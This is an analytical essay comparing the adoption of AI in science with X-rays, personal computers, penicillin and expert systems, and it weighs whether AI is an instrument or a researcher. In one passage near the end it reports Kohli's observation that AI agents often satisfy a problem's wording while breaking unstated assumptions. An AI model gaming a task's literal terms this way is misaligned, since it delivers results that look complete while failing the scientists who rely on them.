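X-rays, a much older technology, outpaced AI on a different measure, the time from discovery to practical use. The statistician Mark Palko collected the early dates in *The Impact of X-Rays* (Observational Epidemiology, 2024) to show how badly people underestimate the speed of past technologies. On 11 January 1896, John Hall-Edwards, in Birmingham, X-rayed a needle stuck in an associate's hand. That was 64 days after Röntgen's discovery and 6 days after the first newspaper report. Hall-Edwards used X-rays in surgery on 14 February, and by the end of that month 46 experimenters in North America had taken up the technique.

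Forty-six people are not many, and Palko's dates stop long before X-rays were part of ordinary care. The ranking changes with the interval.

| What one measures | X-rays | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| From discovery or method to general availability | A few months | About 5 years, from 2017 to ChatGPT |
| Reach about four years after that | 1.3% of patients at one American hospital | About 61% of American adults |
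| Routine use in a quick field | About 3 years, in German hip surgery | About 3 years, in editing biomedical papers |
| Routine use in a slower field | 14 to 25 years, for fractures at the same hospital | Not yet known |

X-rays lead in the first row because physicists already had the tubes. Language models lead in the second, partly because people already had computers and phones. The second row also compares unlike things, since almost anyone can find a use for a chatbot, while a healthy person doesn't need an X-ray. The tie in the third row makes AI look a little better than it should. The surgeons relied on X-rays to decide whether a treatment had worked, while a biologist who uses a chatbot to tidy a paragraph has not changed much about the research.

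About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, while about 20 per cent had adopted personal computers within three years of the first mass-market PC. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this comparison unfair because a computer was expensive and a chatbot can be free. Someone who paid for a computer probably expected to use it a lot, so 20 per cent of adults buying one may be stronger evidence of demand than 40 per cent trying something free. But a low price helps AI spread, so there is no reason to adjust for it when forecasting how soon AI will be everywhere.

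Some critics would drop the personal computer from the reference class, the set of past cases that someone uses to make a prediction. oliviahelens would instead use social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years. Those cases make it more reasonable to predict that AI will spread quickly, but they also make its speed less remarkable, because several phone apps have matched ChatGPT's growth in its first two months.

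Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI may have spread more slowly than personal computers if adoption is measured by something like hours of use rather than number of users. They give no figures in that passage for the hours people spent on early personal computers, so this remains a conjecture. The AI Futures Project replies that time spent is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. X-rays support this reply, because an exposure that takes seconds can change weeks of treatment. Hours of use still help in estimating how much working time AI could save.

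## Whether AI is comparable to a scientific instrument

Comparing the spread of AI with the spread of X-ray machines assumes they are the same kind of thing. Some people at AI companies describe AI as a new scientific instrument, and some economists class it as a method of invention. Others think it is turning into a researcher. Forecasts depend on how AI is classified, because an instrument does little until many people learn to use it, while a company could run thousands of artificial researchers itself.

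### A telescope for data

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's scientific work, calls AI "our newest instrument" in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), placing it in a line with the telescope, the microscope and the computer. He credits the company's head, Demis Hassabis, with the idea of AI as the "ultimate lens" on reality.

One of Kohli's main examples is GNoME, a program that predicts which arrangements of atoms form stable crystals. It learned from about 48,000 known stable materials and proposed 2.2 million new ones, including 380,000 that it rated as the most stable. Kohli compares this to a telescope scanning the sky and equates it to 800 years of scientific progress.

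The comparison is misleading in one respect. A telescope collects light from moons that exist, whereas GNoME only calculates that its crystals would be stable, and they may never have existed anywhere. Experiments have confirmed fewer than 0.2 per cent of the predictions, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *从“工具”到“搭档” AI应怎样助力科研* (2026). That is fewer than 760 crystals if the percentage refers to the 380,000. The figure is probably low because researchers have tried to make so few of the crystals, so it doesn't show that the predictions are wrong. But it does make the claim of 800 years of progress premature, and Kohli accepts that chemists still have to make and test the materials.

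AI is more like a telescope when it works on real observations. Researchers at Harvard and Google used AI to reconstruct the cells and connections in a piece of human brain tissue half the size of a grain of rice, from more than a petabyte of electron microscope images. AI made a picture from measurements that nobody could read, as computers did for Kendrew's group.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, compare AI with the microscope because both take skill to use. They quote the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that people learn through practice to tell real structures from flaws in the specimen or the lens. Reading early X-ray pictures took a similar skill. This skill is harder to learn with language models, because their errors can appear anywhere and look like the rest of the output. A researcher quoted in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) warns that one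 invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report. AlphaFold is more like a good instrument, since it gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted structure.

### Search guided by judgment

Agrawal and colleagues also treat AI as a method of invention, building on the work of Cockburn, Henderson and Stern. They call it a "general purpose meta-technology", meaning a general-purpose technology for developing other technologies. They model research as a four-stage search and illustrate the model with a team looking for a drug that binds to a faulty protein.

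| Stage | What the team looks for | What its symbol measures |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A problem worth solving, such as a faulty protein that no drug binds to | α, the chance of finding a question in a given period |
| Idea | A family of molecules that might bind to it | β, how readily existing ideas combine into a useful new one |
| Design | A particular molecule to try | γ, the chance that a test succeeds |
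| Testing | Whether the molecule binds | δ, the number of tests a scientist can do in a given period |

If A is the stock of existing ideas and S the number of scientists, new ideas arrive at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \alpha\beta\gamma\delta\, A S$$

AI has so far helped most with design. Suppose one molecule in 1,000 would work and a laboratory can test five a week. If it chose molecules at random, it would need 200 weeks on average to find one that works. If AI suggests molecules that each have a 1 in 50 chance of working, the average falls to 10 weeks, even though each test takes as long as before.

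The model is less convincing about ideas. The chance that a team finds one worth pursuing is

$$p = 1 - e^{-\beta A}$$

Agrawal and colleagues assume that this chance is small, in which case doubling β nearly doubles it. Doubling β raises the chance from 9.5 to 18 per cent when βA = 0.1, but only from 95 to 99.8 per cent when βA = 3. According to Google DeepMind, most scientists have plenty of ideas and struggle to decide which to pursue. If so, the simplified formula greatly overstates what they would gain from an AI that only supplied more ideas.

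Hassabis has listed three conditions that make a design problem suitable for AI: too many possibilities to check one by one, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data. Protein structure met all three, largely because crystallographers had filled the Protein Data Bank. Researchers in a field without such data have to create it first, much as each farming district had to wait for a hybrid corn variety suited to it.

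In the model, people contribute judgment, which Agrawal and colleagues define as the ability to see the practical and moral significance of actual and possible states of the world. One of their examples is a study of judges who decide whether to detain defendants before trial. An algorithm altered defendants' photographs step by step to raise the chance of release, and people who compared the altered faces with the originals noticed that they were better groomed and fuller. People thus turned the pattern the algorithm had found into a testable hypothesis.

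Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgment will stay hard for AI for about ten years, but their own figures give this weak support. They cite ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The best AI score rose from about 9 per cent in early 2024 to 87.5 per cent by the end of that year. Scores on a harder version were only a few per cent in 2025, but by January 2026 the best system had reached 54.2 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for an individual person. Puzzles are much simpler than research, so these scores do not show that AI has good scientific judgment, but their rapid rise is a reason to doubt that AI will lack it for ten years.

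### Designing new instruments

Krauss argues that new tools drive major discoveries. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026) traces a similar view back to Derek de Solla Price, who held in the 1960s that new laboratory tools often come before new theories. If Krauss and Price are right, AI might contribute most by designing new instruments rather than by helping researchers use the ones they have.

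The physicist Mario Krenn imagines a space of all possible physics experiments that contains "a fantastic new microscope or gravitational wave detector", as he told Quanta Magazine in *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025). His program Melvin searches for arrangements of standard optical parts, such as mirrors and beam splitters. According to *When AI meets quantum information* (2026), this kind of search has found previously unknown layouts for producing unusual quantum states.

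A newer system, AI-Mandel, takes ideas from the literature and uses a specialised program to turn them into experiment designs. *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents* (2025) reports that the system's developers found two of the ideas interesting enough to write separate papers about them. Quantum optics suits this approach because most experiments use a small set of parts and a computer can calculate what each arrangement would do. A new microscope for living cells would be much harder to evaluate without building it.

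Even an excellent design has to be turned into a working instrument that other people can operate, which took about 15 years for nuclear magnetic resonance. AI-designed instruments could therefore produce important results early for the people who build them and still spread slowly.

AI may also require changes to existing instruments. In February 2026, more than 25 researchers called for a fundamental redesign of scientific equipment, in a statement announced in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Unlocking the AI for Science Revolution* (2026). They said current equipment was a bottleneck for autonomous laboratories, which attracted nearly $2 billion in commitments in 2025. If they are right, AI still lacks suitable instruments, just as electric motors at first lacked factories designed around them.

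### From instrument to researcher

The main objection to all these comparisons is that AI systems increasingly choose questions, interpret results and improve their own design, which an X-ray tube doesn't do. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, considers this a difference of kind. He counts AlphaFold and GNoME as advanced instruments because people defined the task, the data and the goal. He contrasts them with Claude's work on a combinatorics problem that had occupied the computer scientist Donald Knuth for several weeks. Claude solved it in a few hours, after about thirty attempts at different approaches.

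*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) divides the field more finely. An assistant helps with a single activity under close direction, while an agentic system carries out a long series of computing tasks. A self-driving laboratory chooses and runs physical experiments within a set area. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for a system that also forms hypotheses and revises them based on the results. By this definition, AI Scientists existed before ChatGPT. King's robot Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them and made new findings, which his team reported in 2009.

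AI companies now credit their systems with discoveries. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that 950 Claude agents working together had made their first discovery in molecular biology. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, 2026) reports the criticism that such claims misrepresent science, in which knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. The companies have a commercial reason to call their systems discoverers. For forecasting, who gets the credit matters less than how much human time each result still requires.

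Some kinds of interpretation already take little time. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Anthropic gave Claude a contract laboratory's raw NMR and mass spectrometry files with a two-sentence request. Claude returned finished analyses in 23 and 19 minutes, and put the purity of a compound at 96.4 per cent, against the laboratory's 96.33. In the 1950s, Varian had to teach chemists to read NMR spectra before it could sell them many machines.

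The possibility that AI will improve its own design has the largest consequences for forecasts. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues as follows:

1. AI can now solve extremely hard problems if someone states them precisely. In October 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.
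2. Mathematicians also want new concepts and questions, which AI rarely supplies. AI companies mainly want methods that work, and can measure whether they do, for example by how well a model predicts text it has not seen.
3. AI should therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. His evidence includes an assessment by METR, an independent organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR found that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If so, AI alone made this work 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

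The first step of Patel's argument is well supported. When Kohli wrote his essay, AI had not solved a Millennium Prize problem. A week after Patel published his, Alpöge released Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. The second step is more doubtful. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a critic who says that most of the work lies in finding a measure of intelligence that AI cannot game. Patel replies that predicting unseen text is already a reliable measure, and suggests others, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He also concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, including editing his videos.

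Other tools already help improve their successors. Engineers design computers on computers, and each structure in the Protein Data Bank makes some later ones easier to solve. A tool that took over most of the research into its own design would be new. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how soon that might happen. The researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that rapid feedback of this kind will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

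### What experiments and judgment still limit

Outside mathematics and computing, researchers usually have to test ideas physically. Google DeepMind, which has good reason to stress what its systems can do, says that AI has made hypotheses easy to produce while testing remains slow and expensive, so in much of science "the lab sets the pace".

In the company's best-known example, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria pass on resistance to antibiotics. They described the problem, but not their unpublished answer, to DeepMind's Co-Scientist. Within two days it ranked their explanation first among five. Zhang (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, reports that Tiago Costa, a microbiologist at Imperial, compared research to a 100-metre race in which AI lets scientists start at the 30-metre mark. That would make research about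 1.4 times as fast, which is useful but far less than reducing most of a decade to two days.

In another test, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of Peltz's drugs worked on human liver cells, while two of the AI's did. This is weak evidence that the AI chose better, because if all five drugs had been equally promising, both successes would have been among the AI's three picks 30 per cent of the time.

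*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, by Peter Hall, describes a study by Google, DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers used AI heavily but that it helped less in the laboratory. Anthropic itself notes that most recent AI discoveries come from areas where results can be checked fairly quickly. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains that biomedicine differs from mathematics because each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Xinhua cites a Boston Consulting Group report that tens of billions of dollars invested in AI drug development had not yet produced an approved drug.

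AI still relies on people for a good deal of judgment, but this limit is less likely to last. When a Stanford scientist gave the AI system Kosmos a dataset of 30 million rows, it ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. It found an unknown feature of cancer cells only after she corrected it. Kohli says that AI agents often satisfy the wording of a problem while breaking an assumption that the scientists forgot to state. King likens AI-written laboratory protocols to a soufflé recipe in the hands of an inexperienced cook. Better models could reduce all these errors, but they cannot remove the wait for a mouse to mature.

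Most developers still plan for people to stay in charge. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) tried AI agents on six projects, including device design and hardware control, with a physicist directing the work and responsible for the results. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) also expect people to frame the problems and make the critical judgments. These are sensible ways to use present systems, but we can infer little from them about what will be necessary in 2035.

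The comparison to a scientific instrument therefore fits experimental biology reasonably well, because AI proposes ideas and interprets results there, but the speed of most projects still depends on people and equipment. It already fits poorly in the parts of mathematics where AI can produce a proof and a computer can check it.

### The Manhattan Project or penicillin?

In late 2025 the US Department of Energy announced the Genesis Mission, a plan to connect supercomputers, AI and quantum technology across its national laboratories. It aims to double scientific productivity within ten years, which requires growth of about 7 per cent a year. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, one of the mission's main architects, has compared its ambition to the Apollo programme and its urgency to the Manhattan Project. Jeannot, who reports the remark, regards Genesis as chiefly a response to competition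 with China.

Genesis has little in common with the Manhattan Project except urgency. The Manhattan Project had one customer and one product, and a single explosion in July 1945 showed that the product worked. No comparable event could show that Genesis had met its goal of doubling scientific productivity. If productivity were measured by the number of papers, language models might get much of the way to that goal without improving science. Agrawal and colleagues prefer a measure based on the growth of ideas per researcher, and by that measure productivity has been falling for years in many fields.

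Penicillin is a closer model for the problem AI has created in experimental science, where many fields now have more promising hypotheses than they can test. In 1941 researchers had a promising substance but far too little capacity to produce it. The government helped expand production by bringing firms together and giving them priority for scarce materials. Genesis is supposed to open the Department of Energy's experimental facilities to universities and AI companies, which could relieve the shortage of testing capacity.

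The resemblance is weaker in how progress can be measured. Penicillin makers all wanted more units of the same drug, and they could use Heatley's plate test to see quickly which changes had worked. Genesis covers energy, materials, biotechnology and nuclear security, which share no such test. AI companies also have investors and customers already, so a guaranteed government purchase would change their plans less than it changed the drug companies'.

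The wartime effort to synthesise penicillin failed, which suggests that Genesis is more likely to succeed where it expands proven work, such as making and measuring predicted materials, than where it depends on AI agents to make fundamental discoveries on schedule.

### Tools that the comparisons leave out

The physicist Freeman Dyson counted about twenty scientific revolutions driven by tools in the past 500 years, according to *Role of Mathematics in Physical Sciences*. The number shows that tools matter, but it doesn't help in judging a new tool, because a list of revolutions excludes every tool that failed to start one. Suppose scientists had hailed 100 tools as revolutionary and only 20 had started revolutions. Every tool on a list of those 20 would have had enthusiastic early supporters, but only one in five tools with such support would have succeeded.

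Reassuring comparisons can have the same fault. Scientific American's *Don’t Panic. AI Isn’t Coming to End Scientific Exploration* suggests that AI may be joining the many once-revolutionary tools that are now ordinary laboratory equipment, but that comparison only includes tools that survived.

Some of the missing cases come from AI's own past. From the 1960s, researchers built "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. One of them, DENDRAL, worked out molecular structures from chemical data as well as experts could. Cosmos Institute's *Science Needs Scientists* lists others, including MYCIN, which identified bacteria, and PROSPECTOR, which analysed minerals. Manyika (2026) recalls in *Introductory Notes* that the approach was in trouble by the late 1980s because extracting rules from experts was slow and expensive and the programs could not handle unusual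 cases. Someone who compared DENDRAL with the microscope in 1975 could have cited its expert-level performance, as people do for AI today.

Current AI learns from data, so it avoids the obstacle that stopped expert systems, at least in fields with plenty of data. Adam is a stronger reason to doubt that artificial researchers will spread quickly. It had completed the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment by 2009, yet 17 years later Google DeepMind still describes automated laboratories as expensive, suited only to some fields and early in their development.

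A useful comparison should therefore identify the feature that AI shares with an earlier tool and the complement that determined whether that tool succeeded. It should also include similar tools that failed. The table lists the shared feature and the complement for three successes and one disappointment.

| Earlier tool | Feature shared with AI | Decisive complement | AI's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
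| Hospital X-rays | People could get it before organisations knew how to use it | Probably staff whose job was to run it | Many individual users, but patchy training and funding |
| Hybrid corn | The method had to be applied afresh in each place | Breeders and varieties for each district | Good data in some fields, little in others |
| Penicillin | Promising results outran the capacity to exploit them | Fermentation skill and a quick test | Quick tests in mathematics, slow ones in biology |
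| Expert systems | They matched specialists on narrow tasks | Experts' time to write the rules, which ran short | Learns from data instead, but still needs experts to catch errors |
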